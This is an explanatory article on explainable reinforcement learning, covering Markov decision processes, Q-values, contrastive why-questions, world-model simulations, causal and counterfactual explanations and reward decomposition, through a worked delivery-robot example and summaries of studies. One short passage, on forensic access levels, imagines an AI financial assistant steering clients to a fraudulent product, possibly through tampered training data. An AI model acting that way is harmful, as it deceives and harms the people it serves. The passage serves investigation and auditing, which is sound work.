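# Explaining the actions of AI agents when the policy is private or a deep network

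## What does it take to explain an agent's action?

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and then observes the result. Delivery robots, game-playing programs, traffic-light controllers and chatbots that book flights are all agents. To explain an agent's action is to tell a person why the agent took that action rather than another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to do this for agents that learn by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field, nearly all of which start from the same mathematical description of an agent's situation.

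### The agent, its world and its numbers

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) also includes a discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

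A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action for each state, or the probability of each action if the rule involves chance. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns the agent as much reward as possible over time. Training uses the reward function, but once training ends, the policy can turn inputs into actions without it.

A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It is an estimate of the transition function, which describes how the world actually responds. An engineer can write the model by hand or a program can learn it, and an agent can act well without one.

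The last basic quantity is the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the policy's next action, averaged over the possible next states.

Take a delivery robot at a junction. The left corridor reaches the customer in 2 steps and the right corridor in 4. Each step costs 1 and delivery earns 10. On the left the robot slips with probability 0.3, which costs 10, though it still delivers. With no discounting, the Q-values are:

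Q(left) = 10 − 2 − 0.3 × 10 = 5

Q(right) = 10 − 4 = 6

A policy that picks the action with the higher Q-value sends the robot right, though the right corridor's Q-value is only slightly higher. The left corridor's Q-value of 5 is an average over trips worth 8 without a slip and −2 with one. On seven days out of ten, the left corridor would have turned out better than the right.

The robot's builders don't need to do this sum. In Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each experience, it moves the relevant entry a fraction of the way towards the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. Suppose the fraction is 0.1, the table starts at zero and each corridor counts as one choice. A first trip to the left without a slip raises Q(left) to 0.8. After many trips, some with slips, the entry hovers around 5. Training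 has combined the risk of a slip, the penalty for it and the length of the corridor into one total, so the finished table holds two numbers and no record of the slippery floor. Someone who reads the table can tell that the robot will go right but learns very little about why.

A table works for one junction but fails when the input is a camera image, because almost no image occurs twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network and trains it by trial and error to collect more reward. One well-known method, the Deep Q-Network, trains the network to output a Q-value for every action. Another, Proximal Policy Optimization, adjusts the action probabilities directly, so the resulting policy may not include Q-values.

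When a robot uses cameras, we also need to distinguish a state from an observation. An observation is the input the policy receives. The state of the robot's world includes how wet the left corridor is, but a wet floor and a polished one may look alike in the camera image. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the standard formal definition, in which the agent receives an observation drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the state of the world. Since one observation can leave the state uncertain, many policies use the history, which is the whole record of what the agent has observed and done so far. A person watching the robot on a security monitor sees something different from what the policy receives.

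Agents built on large language models fit this scheme. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the language model is the policy, the history is its input, and its actions are mostly text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this with the older way of training chatbots, in which each episode ends after one prompt and one response. An agent that calls tools over many turns acts in a world that changes between its actions, much as the robot does.

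### Why right rather than left?

Suppose someone sees the robot turn right and asks why. "Because the customer is that way" is true but doesn't help, since the left corridor also leads to the customer. The questioner almost certainly means "why right rather than left?". Philosophers call what happened the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys philosophy and psychology research on how people explain things to each other. The first finding it presents is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, typically because they had expected the other.

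Miller uses the example of why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action. The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule is that an explanation should cite a cause that is in the history of the fact but missing from that of the foil. For the robot, with "left" as the foil, the answer is that the left corridor has an expected slipping cost of 3 and saves only 2 in steps. With "staying put" as the foil, the answer is the 10 for delivery, and the slippery floor hardly matters. A contrast also leaves less to explain, since the answer only needs to include the differences between the two cases.

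In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people the plans that a planning program had produced for three scenarios, and gathered 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 89.9% of the total as contrastive questions about a particular decision. The study is small, and the percentage depends on how the researchers classified the questions. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan rather than not in it. A plain "why did it do that?" takes this form when someone spells out the contrast. Lipton thought that adding "rather than not" doesn't narrow the question, because a full answer would still have to list every cause. Only 35 questions compared one action with another, as in "why right rather than left?" Some philosophers also reject the claim that every why-question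 contains a hidden contrast, and hold that people sometimes just want to know how something came about. Still, very few of the 15 participants asked how the planner worked in general.

When the foil is not stated, the explainer has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, had 200 people read short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group judged which alternative a person asking "why?" had in mind. Their choices correlated strongly with what a separate group thought could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with what people had predicted beforehand (0.58) or found most similar to the actual event (0.62). So the most likely foil is what seems, in hindsight, to have been the natural alternative. The study also gave the task to four language models. Their most frequent choice matched the human one in 12 of 15 scenes for Llama-3.1-70B,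 10 for GPT-5.2, and only 5 or 6 for two much smaller models. A program that answers why-questions about an agent would do well to state the foil it has assumed.

### Why sequences are harder than single predictions

Much of explainable AI was developed for programs that make one prediction at a time, such as image classifiers. One popular technique, feature attribution, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. On the robot's camera image, it might highlight a shiny patch of floor. This shows that the patch influenced the decision, but not that a slip would have serious consequences or that the robot would have delivered either way. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for learned policies in general: attribution can identify the features behind an action without showing how the action serves the agent's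 long-term objective. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) adds that a method confined to one time step will miss poor decisions whose damage appears only later.

A single action is difficult to explain fully because its Q-value depends on everything the policy does afterwards, so the explanation has to include later actions. If the robot always wandered for three extra steps after turning right, Q(right) would fall from 6 to 3 and left would be the better choice, although nothing at the junction had changed.

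The way reinforcement learning agents are trained also makes their actions harder to explain. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, attribute the shortage of explanation methods for these agents partly to delayed rewards and to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions earned a delayed reward. Unlike a classifier's training photographs, which don't change with its guesses, an agent's training examples also depend on one another, because each action affects what the agent encounters next.

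In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on an ordinary classification task and on two benchmarks for language-model agents, one of them about airline customer service. On the classification task, the methods ranked the features consistently (a rank correlation of 0.86). On the agent benchmarks, they could show which broad qualities were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably find what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. A second approach did better, in which a language model read the log of each run, without knowing how the run had ended, and marked violations of a fixed list of requirements. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The marks show an engineer where a run broke down, but they do not yet explain why the policy lost track, and they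 are themselves a language model's judgements.

### What people can ask about

A turn at a junction is only one thing about an agent that might need explaining. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pools three surveys of the field and sorts the papers by explanation target, the thing a method sets out to explain.

| Target | A question about the robot | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did it turn right at this junction just now? | 105 |
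| Trajectory | Which moments of this morning's trip decided how it went? | 11 |
| Policy | How does it choose its routes in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is it trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning process | How did training come to produce this policy? | 17 |

Nine in ten papers explain either a single action or the policy as a whole. These categories overlap. Saulières classifies methods that produce a readable policy under "policy", although readers can also use such a policy to explain a single action. The small number of papers on trajectories stands out more, because success and failure often depend on the whole run.

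What an explanation should target depends on who is asking and when. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users first asked general questions to check that the system's model of the task was right. Once they trusted the model, they asked about specific actions.

The target is also separate from the source, which is the information used to explain it. In *D'BEAST* (2026), the target is a driving agent's choice to brake and steer left at a junction rather than go straight on. The source is the training log, which the method searches for the bad experiences that the preference depends on.

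Rachum and colleagues argue that the list lacks an entry for recurring behaviour. They imagine a music service that works well except that it answers 10% of requests with the same song, "The Final Countdown". The operators want an explanation for this habit. No single play needs explaining, because the song is a reasonable choice each time, and an explanation of the whole policy would be too broad, since most of what it does is fine.

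They propose defining a behaviour as a function from policies to a number, m: Π → ℝ, where Π is the set of possible policies and a higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Such a behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and is limited to certain situations. In practice, one chooses a set of observations and averages some function of the policy's action probabilities over them. For tailgating, the set contains moments when the car ahead is close, and the measure is the average probability that the agent does not slow down. For the delivery robot, one could collect images of many junctions where the shorter corridor is slippery and average the probability of taking the longer one. A contrast between two actions can also be defined this way. At a given observation, m is the probability of going right minus the probability of going left,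 which is 1 for this robot.

The definition of m uses only the probabilities of actions that people associate with crashes and other consequences, not the consequences themselves. One can therefore compute m without running a simulation and, when the policy is a neural network, calculate how m would change with each of the network's weights. This makes it possible to investigate why m is high using methods that already exist for other purposes. One method compares the direction in which a training example pushed the weights with the direction that raises m, to find the examples that contributed to the habit. Another looks for the smallest change to the policy that would lower m to a chosen level, then inspects where the policy had to change.

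Rachum and colleagues describe these adaptations but do not build them. They do supply a driving simulator and a sample measure for collisions, built from six hand-picked situations in which the agent steered or accelerated into a crash. The weakness of such a measure is that its results depend on which situations are chosen. A measure of overtaking based on the moment when the next car is 20 metres ahead will give a low score to a policy that pulls out at 10 metres, even if it overtakes just as often as one that pulls out at 20. A policy's action probabilities may also be arbitrary in situations it never gets into, so a measure that includes them can mislead.

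### What the explainer can reach

These methods require different levels of access from the policy's owner. With open access, such as a copy of the delivery robot's network, the explainer can read the policy's internals, including its weights and activations. With query access, the explainer can choose inputs, such as invented junctions, and see what the policy does with them. With observation-only access, the explainer can only watch the robot in the corridor. Computing a behaviour measure requires query access, and computing its sensitivity to the weights requires open access. An observer can only estimate the measure from the junctions the robot happens to reach.

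People use the term "black box" for both the second level and the third. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses it for access that includes the freedom to design inputs and query the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies it to an investigator who has only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, often after the harm has happened. It also describes a common position in between, in which a company runs another firm's model and holds the logs, instructions and records of tool use, but not the weights or the training data.

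In one imagined case, an AI financial assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Three parties investigate the same event with different access to the system. The firm that deployed the assistant can align the logs and replay the parts it controls. The model's provider can check whether tampered training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees the harmful outputs and must reason from a stand-in model, so it has less confidence in the result.

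A private policy is one that the explainer cannot inspect, because its owner withholds it or another party runs it. The explainer may still be able to query the policy, as when a company sells access to a model without releasing it.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

Access matters because an explanation can convince people and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They give the example of a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation is the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

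The same doubt applies to the junction sum. "The detour costs 2 and the risk of slipping costs 3" is convincing, and the arithmetic is right. But suppose the builders kept the left corridor shut throughout training, and the network learned to turn right at every junction. The sum would then show that turning right is a good idea, but not why the robot did it. Miller calls such an account a justification, as distinct from an explanation of how the decision came about. The robot's behaviour at this one junction can't show whether the network compared the two costs or always turns right.

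People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to a policy unless they already understand the policy. They may also work better with explanations that are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation is possible, because every explanation simplifies, so they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. This remains difficult. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary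 from one task or model to another.

### Where explanations come from, and what gets in the way

An explanation of the robot's action can draw on a world model, which predicts that the robot may slip if it takes the left corridor. It can also draw on the reward function, which defines what training rewarded or penalized, and some methods split this function into parts to help explain actions. A third source is a policy that people can read, such as "take the longer corridor when the shorter one is wet". The robot may follow that rule directly, or the rule may be a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the robot's network.

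The owner may keep the policy private. Even if the policy is open to inspection, it may be a neural network so complex that a person learns nothing from reading its weights. The robot's observations may also be processed so heavily that the policy's inputs no longer match anything a person would notice in the corridor.

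## What can a model of the world explain?

To explain why a robot turned right rather than left, an explainer can use a world model to predict what would follow from each turn and report the difference. The explainer can do this without reading the policy's weights, but it has to know what the robot would do after either turn, so it needs at least query access to the policy or a good imitation of it.

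### Running both actions forward

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic method. It starts from the current state, gets the policy's action, uses the world model to predict the next state, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. It then does the same for the foil and compares the two runs. If nobody has written a world model, a program can learn one from the agent's experience.

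The foil takes more work than the fact, because a question rarely specifies everything the agent should have done instead. In their example, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns this question into a second policy by adding a bonus to the actions the user named:

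Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q_t is the learned Q-value, Q_I is the bonus and Q_f is the value that guides the foil policy. The bonus is large enough near the current state for the foil policy to choose the user's action, and it shrinks with distance from that state. The simulated agent therefore follows the suggestion for a while and then returns to its usual behaviour. This suits the question because someone who asks "why not left?" usually wants to know what this robot would have done in the left corridor, which may differ from what an ideal robot would have done. But this step uses the agent's Q-values, which the owner of a private policy may not release.

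A raw simulation is a list of coordinates and numbers, so van der Waa and colleagues train classifiers to translate states into concepts such as "next to the forest", and actions into good or bad outcomes such as "in a trap". The explanation lists the outcomes that occur in one run but not in the other. In a pilot survey, they showed 82 people pairs of example explanations. People tended to prefer the ones that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information over those about a single action. The survey measured preference and not understanding, and the best next move in this grid was mostly obvious.

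A long simulation still needs to be shortened. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) does this by finding the states that are hardest to avoid. Its agent has to fetch a key, pass through a door and reach a goal. For each state on the best route, the program takes some random actions inside the world model, follows the policy again, and counts how often the agent has to pass through that state again. States with high counts become subgoals. The program then simulates the route the questioner had in mind and presents the first subgoal that route misses, such as the door. In a study with 60 people, participants rated the subgoals above randomly chosen steps and found them more succinct than the full route, although many seemed to want the details when they had to predict where the agent would go. The counts will be wrong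 if the world model is badly trained.

A contrastive explanation can be shorter than a complete one because it leaves out what fact and foil have in common. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared the two kinds for whole policies in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Complete explanations generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. To use a contrast, the reader has to keep the other policy in mind, and that effort can cancel the benefit of a shorter explanation.

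A more basic problem is that Van der Waa and colleagues build their explanations from the single most probable run, although they note that one could model the whole distribution of runs instead. At the junction, the most probable trip down the left corridor has no slip and is worth 8, against 6 for the right corridor, so the explanation would make the right turn look like a mistake.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, criticise the method for this neglect of less likely runs. They add that small errors in a learned world model build up over a long simulation. Their alternative skips the simulation and learns the expected outcome at each future step directly:

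O_h(s, a) = the expected outcome h steps after taking action a in state s and then following the policy

If the outcome is reward, the discounted sum of these values is the Q-value. Suppose the robot's slips always happen on the second step. The expected rewards are then −1 and 6 on the left, and −1, −1, −1 and 9 on the right, which add up to 5 and 6, as before. The outcome can also be an event, such as a slip. The probability of a slip is 0 and then 0.3 on the left, and 0 at every step on the right, which answers the question and shows the risk.

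### What would have happened on that trip?

Suppose the robot takes the right-hand route on Tuesday and arrives late, and the customer asks whether it would have slipped on the left-hand one. The world model gives a 0.3 probability of slipping, but that is an average over wet and dry days, and the customer wants to know about Tuesday specifically.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened can't by itself determine what would have happened under a different action, however much data it has. The data never contain the results of two different actions on the same occasion. Suppose one action gives a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The other action would also have given U in one possible world, and 1 − U in another. Each action produces the same distribution of numbers in both worlds, so the data can't show which world is the real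 one. But if the first action gave 0.9, the second would have given 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other.

Two simulations can each look plausible and still make a bad comparison. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that if hidden background factors change between the two runs, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision. This matters for blame because the customer is partly asking whether the robot chose badly or was unlucky.

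A partial remedy exists for physical systems in which the action and the disturbance affect the outcome separately, as a boat's engine and the current do. The explainer adds the model's predicted difference between the two actions to the observed outcome. The observed outcome already includes the current's effect, so the new prediction does too. On four simulators, predictions made this way explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46%. *WhatIf* (2026) anchors its predictions for robotic manipulation to the observed outcome in the same way. The remedy fails at sudden contacts, and it would help the customer little, because a slip either happens or doesn't, and a trip down the right-hand corridor provides almost no information about the floor in the left-hand one.

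### From an action to its reward

A forward simulation shows the outcome of an action but not which things in the world link the action to that outcome. A causal model adds arrows between variables, so an explanation can trace the path from the action to the reward. In one such path, the robot turns left onto a wet floor, slips and receives a penalty.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a causal model for an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. People draw the arrows between variables by hand. During training, a program fits an equation to each set of arrows using the agent's experience. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method follows the arrows from that action to the reward and reports the first and last links. To explain why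 the agent didn't build barracks, the method works out when barracks would have been the right choice and reports how the actual conditions differed. In the paper's example, the agent had one supply depot and would have needed three.

In a test of the explanations, 120 people in four equal groups watched clips of the game and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". The group with causal explanations averaged 10.9 out of 16. A group that saw only which variables an action was likely to increase averaged 9.0, and a group with no explanations averaged 8.5. Since answering "I don't know" every time would earn 8, the people without explanations had learned very little about the agent. The causal explanations improved people's predictions but did not produce a statistically significant increase in trust.

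The arrows describe the game, but the policy may not respond to the game as they suggest. Madumal and colleagues checked this by using the fitted equations to predict each agent's next action. The simplest equations were right 94.7% of the time for the StarCraft agent. The best score was 74.2% for a taxi-driving agent and 56.9% for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous actions the method handles poorly. Even the best equations missed about a quarter of the taxi agent's actions, so a causal chain can describe the taxi's world correctly and still fail to explain the agent's choice.

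Drawing the arrows by hand also limits the method to worlds that someone already understands. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) replaces the hand-drawn arrows with statistical tests. The program draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first still helps to predict the second even when all the others are known. It then uses learned weights to select the arrows that matter for a particular action. In an environment designed to contain misleading correlations, this approach recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 90.0% for the weights alone. In a StarCraft task that rewards building marines, the chains of arrows correctly showed that supply depots make barracks possible and that barracks produce marines.

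In StarCraft, the method did not find that more workers bring in more money, a relationship any human player knows. The agent had rarely tried building more workers, so its data didn't show the effect. In a moon-landing task, the method found no causes for the lander coming to rest. This shows only that the data offered too few chances to discover them, though Yu and colleagues take it to mean that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the policy. People also have to choose the variables. The StarCraft interface supplies hundreds, which the researchers reduced to six.

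### What would have to change?

An explainer can also edit the world model and see when the better choice changes. Call the slip probability p. The left corridor is then worth 10 − 2 − 10p, or 8 − 10p, and the right corridor is still worth 6. Left is better when

8 − 10p > 6, that is, when p < 0.2.

The robot turns right because it would slip on 30% of trips through the left corridor, and it would turn left if that fell below 20%. This is more useful than "the left corridor is slippery" because the building's manager can see from it how much less slippery the floor has to be. The robot would also turn left if the right corridor took 6 steps instead of 4, so someone has to decide which change is the smallest or the most relevant.

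A robot that recomputes its Q-values from an accurate model would switch at 0.2, but one that finished training last month may keep turning right on a dry floor unless it can see that the floor is dry and has learned to respond to that. For such a robot, the threshold shows what it would have learned to do if it had been trained in a drier building.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains an agent's behavior by altering the model of the world and retraining the agent in each altered version. In its example, a taxi should collect a passenger but first drives somewhere else. An observer who doesn't know that the taxi needs fuel expects it to go straight to the passenger. The explainer first removes the walls from the model and retrains the taxi, which still makes the detour, so the walls are not the reason. The explainer then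 restores the walls, removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi again. The taxi now drives straight to the passenger, so the need for fuel explains the detour.

A program automates this search using a list of permitted changes, such as ignoring a precondition of an action or treating an action's most likely result as certain. It tries changes one at a time and in combination, retrains the agent after each attempt, and looks for the smallest set that makes the agent do what the observer expected. Training took between 600,000 and a million episodes in each environment. To save time, the program can start from a policy it has already trained and can test related changes as a group. The search was tested in 12 environments, ten of them with a single agent. In each of those ten, its fastest version matched at least 84% of the expected actions. The observers in these tests were planning programs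 that lacked some fact about the environment. A human observer may expect something for a reason that isn't on the list of changes, or for no clear reason.

Finkelstein and colleagues' method requires rerunning the policy's training, but not reading its weights. For a private policy, the training procedure may be as hard to obtain as the weights. The method also explains what this kind of training tends to produce, which may differ from what a particular network learned.

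### Running the world backwards

One can instead leave the trained policy unchanged and look for a different situation in which it would have done what the user wanted. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) generates a picture of such a counterfactual state with a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action that led to it.

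Their agent uses DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model from experience and trains its policy inside that model. The researchers train the reverse model at the same time on the same stored experience, but they remove the rewards and the signals that mark whether an episode continues, reverse the order of the recorded steps, and shift the actions so that each image is paired with the action that came just before it. The reverse model then learns to predict the earlier image and, like DreamerV3, works on a compressed version of it.

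To get an explanation, the user names the action they wanted. The forward model predicts the state this action would have led to, and the reverse model then predicts a state that could have come before it. The user sees this earlier state as a picture beside a snapshot of the actual situation and can look for differences.

The study had 70 participants, 37 with these pictures and 33 without. Everyone watched videos of an agent trying to make coffee in a game-like kitchen. The recipes were invented and used ingredients such as lava, so that common sense wouldn't help. The researchers had tampered with the kitchen in each of four scenarios. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four phrases to say what had gone wrong, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

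| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. People who had the pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time. The first scenario was still hard with the pictures. A policy can come to depend on seeing an object that plays no part in the recipe, and people seem slow to suspect this.

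Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from these numbers. First, the researchers deliberately overfitted the agents by training each one in a single kitchen where nothing ever moved. The reverse model learned from the same data, so it could produce little except pictures of that kitchen before the tampering. Participants may have done well by spotting the difference between two pictures, and a photograph of the original kitchen might have worked just as well. Second, the study can't rule this out, because the control group saw only the video and the snapshots, with no explanation. The study shows that the pictures help people find a fault in a brittle agent better than no explanation does, but it doesn't compare them with a forward simulation or any other explanation.

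The method also has a logical gap. Singh and colleagues present the generated picture as a state in which the policy would have chosen the wanted action, but the reverse model learns which states came before a given state and action in the training data. The policy may rarely choose the wanted action in those states. Suppose the agent visited state A 1,000 times during training and turned left there 10 times, mostly while exploring. It visited state B 5 times and turned left every time. If both turns lead to the same place, the reverse model will give A twice the probability of B as the earlier state, although the policy nearly always does something else in A.

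The agent's actual state is also a candidate. It is a possible predecessor of the result because the forward model started from it when predicting where the wanted action would lead, yet the policy is known to have chosen a different action there. This probably did little harm in the coffee study, because the tampered kitchens never appeared in training. The problem would be more likely to affect an agent trained in varied surroundings.

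A simple check is to give the generated state to the policy and see which action it chooses, though Singh and colleagues don't report doing this. The check requires only query access, and the explainer can repeat it over many generated states and report how often the policy chooses the wanted action. DreamerV3's policy also depends on an encoded history, which a single picture doesn't show, so the test should supply a matching history. If the policy chooses the wanted action, the explainer can change the actual state towards the generated one, one object at a time, to find which difference changed the action. For a real robot, the most convincing test is to rearrange the room to match the picture and run the robot again.

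### What the agent itself expects

All of these methods use a model of how the world responds, which may differ from what the agent has learned. For an agent with Q-values, "what the agent expects" can be defined as the future events that training averaged together to produce those values. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call these events the agent's intended outcomes and record them while the agent learns.

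Alongside each Q-value, their method keeps a "belief map", H(s, a), which holds the expected discounted number of future visits to every combination of state and action. Each time training adjusts the Q-value, the method adjusts the map by the same fraction α:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) counts the present visit, s′ is the next state and a* is the action with the highest Q-value there. For the delivery robot, a simplified map for the left corridor would hold 2 steps, 0.3 slips and 1 delivery. Multiplying these by their rewards of −1, −10 and 10 and adding the results gives the Q-value of 5. The map for the right corridor would hold 4 steps, no slips and 1 delivery, which gives 6. The Q-table stores only these totals, without the counts that the belief map keeps.

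Yau and colleagues prove that if the map and the Q-values both start at zero and the agent uses a table, the two agree in this way throughout training. The guarantee does not hold for deep Q-learning because neural networks start from random values, but the maps still looked informative in their experiments. The method suits small problems where one can list or draw all the states.

Yau and colleagues also claim that nobody can recover such explanations after ordinary training. Their proof uses an agent that chooses between two branches, then between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1 on the branch it chose. Both branches are worth 2 to an agent that chooses well, so someone who sees only the starting value of 2 can't tell which branch the agent expects to take. They conclude that no post-hoc method can guarantee a correct answer, in this example or in general.

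The example supports a narrower conclusion, that a single value doesn't identify a future. This is true even without a tie between policies. The robot's Q(left) of 5 fits both a 2-step corridor with a slip probability of 0.3 and a 3-step corridor with a slip probability of 0.2. But an explainer usually has more than a single value. With query access to the policy and a model of the branches, the explainer can see which branch the agent takes and what the agent does next. The explainer can also determine what would follow from one branch rather than the other, since the best second action on each branch is the one that earns 2.

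Later work confirms that explainers can recover a good deal after training. Ruggeri and colleagues learn the expected outcomes of a finished policy while treating it as a black box, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a policy able to pursue suitably varied goals determines an approximate model of how its world responds. Neither result recovers the particular mixture of experience behind one agent's Q-values, which Yau and colleagues sought. Ordinary training discards that mixture, but an owner who kept a complete training log could rebuild the belief map by replaying the updates in order.

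If there is no log, one can retrain the agent to predict each of the next few rewards separately, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) do in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. In their illustration, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The Q-values are similar, 3.26 for flying up and 3.52 for flying down. The separate predictions are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for flying up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for flying down, so the drone goes down because the coins come sooner. Towers and colleagues prove that the separate predictions add up to the Q-value, and they note that one can't recover the predictions from the Q-value alone. They retrained existing Atari game-playing agents to produce these predictions and kept performance close to the original. However, the retrained network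 is a new agent that learned partly by imitating the old one, and its predictions may differ from whatever caused the old agent's choices.

Two experiments by Yau and colleagues show how far an agent's expectations can differ from a simulation. In one, they trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map gave too much weight to going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped early. A forward simulation with the true odds wouldn't show this mistake. In the other, an agent balances a pole on a cart. Rerunning the simulation from the same start gives the same path, but the agent receives only rounded measurements, so its belief map spreads over many possible futures.

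Training a policy inside a world model, as DreamerV3 does, ties the policy more closely to the model, because errors in the model can become errors in the policy. Yu and colleagues argue similarly for using one model both to train an agent and to explain it. But the trained policy network can still choose an action without running that model, and finding out whether the network contains a world model of its own requires looking inside it.

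Suppose someone repairs the floor and the slip probability in the left corridor falls to 0.05. In a simulation with an up-to-date world model, the left corridor is now worth 7.5 and the right 6, so the robot's right turn looks like a mistake. If the robot kept a belief map from training, that map can explain the turn, because it still records 0.3 slips for the left corridor.

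## What can the reward function explain?

A world model can predict that the robot will slip more often in the left corridor and take more steps in the right one. Choosing between them also requires knowing how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a slip. The reward function provides this number by penalizing one slip as much as ten steps.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

Many reward functions are sums of quantities that people already have names for. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a program for the video game Dota 2, whose reward combined more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Reward decomposition keeps such quantities apart during training and learns a separate Q-value, Q_c(s, a), for each type of reward c. The parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

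Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, the method subtracts the two sets of values part by part. At the junction, the result is:

| Part of the reward | Left | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Time | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Slips | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | +1 |

The delivery part of the reward is the same for either action, so it does not help explain the choice. A belief map could provide the same figures, but it needs an entry for every state and action the agent might reach. A decomposition needs only one number per part for each action, which makes it practical for neural networks.

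With ten or more parts, the last column becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two sets of reasons. The first is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The robot's only disadvantage is 2 on time, so avoiding slips, worth 3, is enough by itself. The second set contains just enough disadvantages to show why every reason in the first set is needed. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of the first set without its smallest member. Here the first set has only one member, so that sum is 0 and the lost time is enough. The explanation is that the robot turned right to avoid slipping, although this takes longer.

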